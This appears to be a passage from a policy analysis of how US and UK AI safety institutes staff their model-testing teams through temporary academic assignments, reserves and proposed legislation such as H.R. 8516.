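Overlapping assignments cost little compared with the value of the knowledge they save. If the hypothetical professor whose assignment costs an agency $249,600 a year stayed three extra months to work alongside a successor, the extra cost would be about $62,400, or 0.6% of CAISI's budget. The law allows this because an assignment can run beyond two years with an extension. The university may be harder to persuade, because it will want the professor back for the start of term.

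Written test procedures help most when they include the reasons for each choice. AISI's Inspect software preserves a test's code, so a newcomer can run it again, but the code alone doesn't give the reasons. A newcomer who saw AISI's old limit of 2.5 million tokens without knowing the reason for it might remove it and spoil the comparison with older models, or keep it and continue to underestimate new ones.

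Procedures also go out of date quickly in this field. A manual for getting good results from a particular model could be useless within a year, whereas one for reviewing grants might last ten. Recording how the team makes decisions, such as when to stop a test or whom to tell about a dangerous result, is probably more useful than documenting every prompt.

Visitors can also come back. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, remains an adviser to it. In the United States, a professor who has spent four years on IPA assignments has to wait a year before starting another, but might be able to serve as a special government employee in the meantime. Someone who returns after a year away will need time to catch up on AI models, but will already know the building, the colleagues and the procedures, and may still have a security clearance.

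### Proposals for reform

Cui and colleagues want the government to handle parts of the IPA centrally so that agencies apply it consistently. The NSF's trouble over supervisors supports this, because one clear written rule at the start would have spared it a reorganisation. Cui and colleagues also suggest using academics to help supervise contractors. An AI institute that hires a testing company could have a professor check the quality of the company's tests. The institute would keep some of that expertise if its permanent staff learned what to ask of the next contractor.

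They think temporary assignments cannot fundamentally change the makeup of the federal workforce, and that the best solution would be to fix ordinary hiring. They still defend assignments because the alternative is sometimes to have no expert at all.

Mahmood sees the same shortage but has more confidence in short terms. The US Tech Force, which OPM announced in December 2025, recruits cohorts of 1,000 technical fellows for one or two years. More than 35,000 people expressed interest in its first month. Fellows will work at most large agencies in teams of about 30 to 40, managed by leaders from the private sector instead of career officials. That may make the jobs more attractive, but it removes the arrangement that worked at the NSF, in which permanent staff learned the work by doing it alongside visitors.

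Mahmood also proposes a Tech Force Reserve of special government employees who would keep their private-sector jobs and serve up to 130 days a year. Congress could give the Pentagon $100 million to cover pay and security clearances in a pilot. The reserve would suit an AI institute's uneven workload, because demand for testers jumps when a developer is about to release a model. Reservists who came back every year would also remember the last round of tests.

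The people with the most relevant skills work for the frontier developers, which creates conflicts of interest. A reservist from OpenAI could hardly test an Anthropic model and return to OpenAI days later. Professors would have some conflicts too, but fewer, and many could work some of the 130 days in the summer. An institute might do better with a reserve made up mainly of its own former assignees.

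Reserves and rotations still need an institution for people to return to. According to Mahmood, CAISI has received only $30 million since its founding in 2024 and has no regular annual appropriation. He wants Congress to establish it in law and protect its mission from political turnover. Without dependable funding, CAISI can't promise many people permanent jobs, so borrowing staff is the natural choice.

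The *American Leadership in AI Act* (H.R. 8516, 2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would partly address this problem by writing the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it on 27 April 2026 with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The House referred it to seven committees, and most bills never get past committee.

The only staffing clause in the bill's CAISI section concerns ordinary hiring. It would extend NIST's special authority to hire critical technical experts from five years to seven. The section doesn't mention IPA assignments or set a minimum number of permanent staff. It would authorise $10 million for fiscal 2027, the same amount CAISI has now, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

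The whole section would expire six years after becoming law. That is longer than any IPA assignment can last, but a good tester choosing between a career at CAISI and a job at a developer might reasonably want a longer guarantee.
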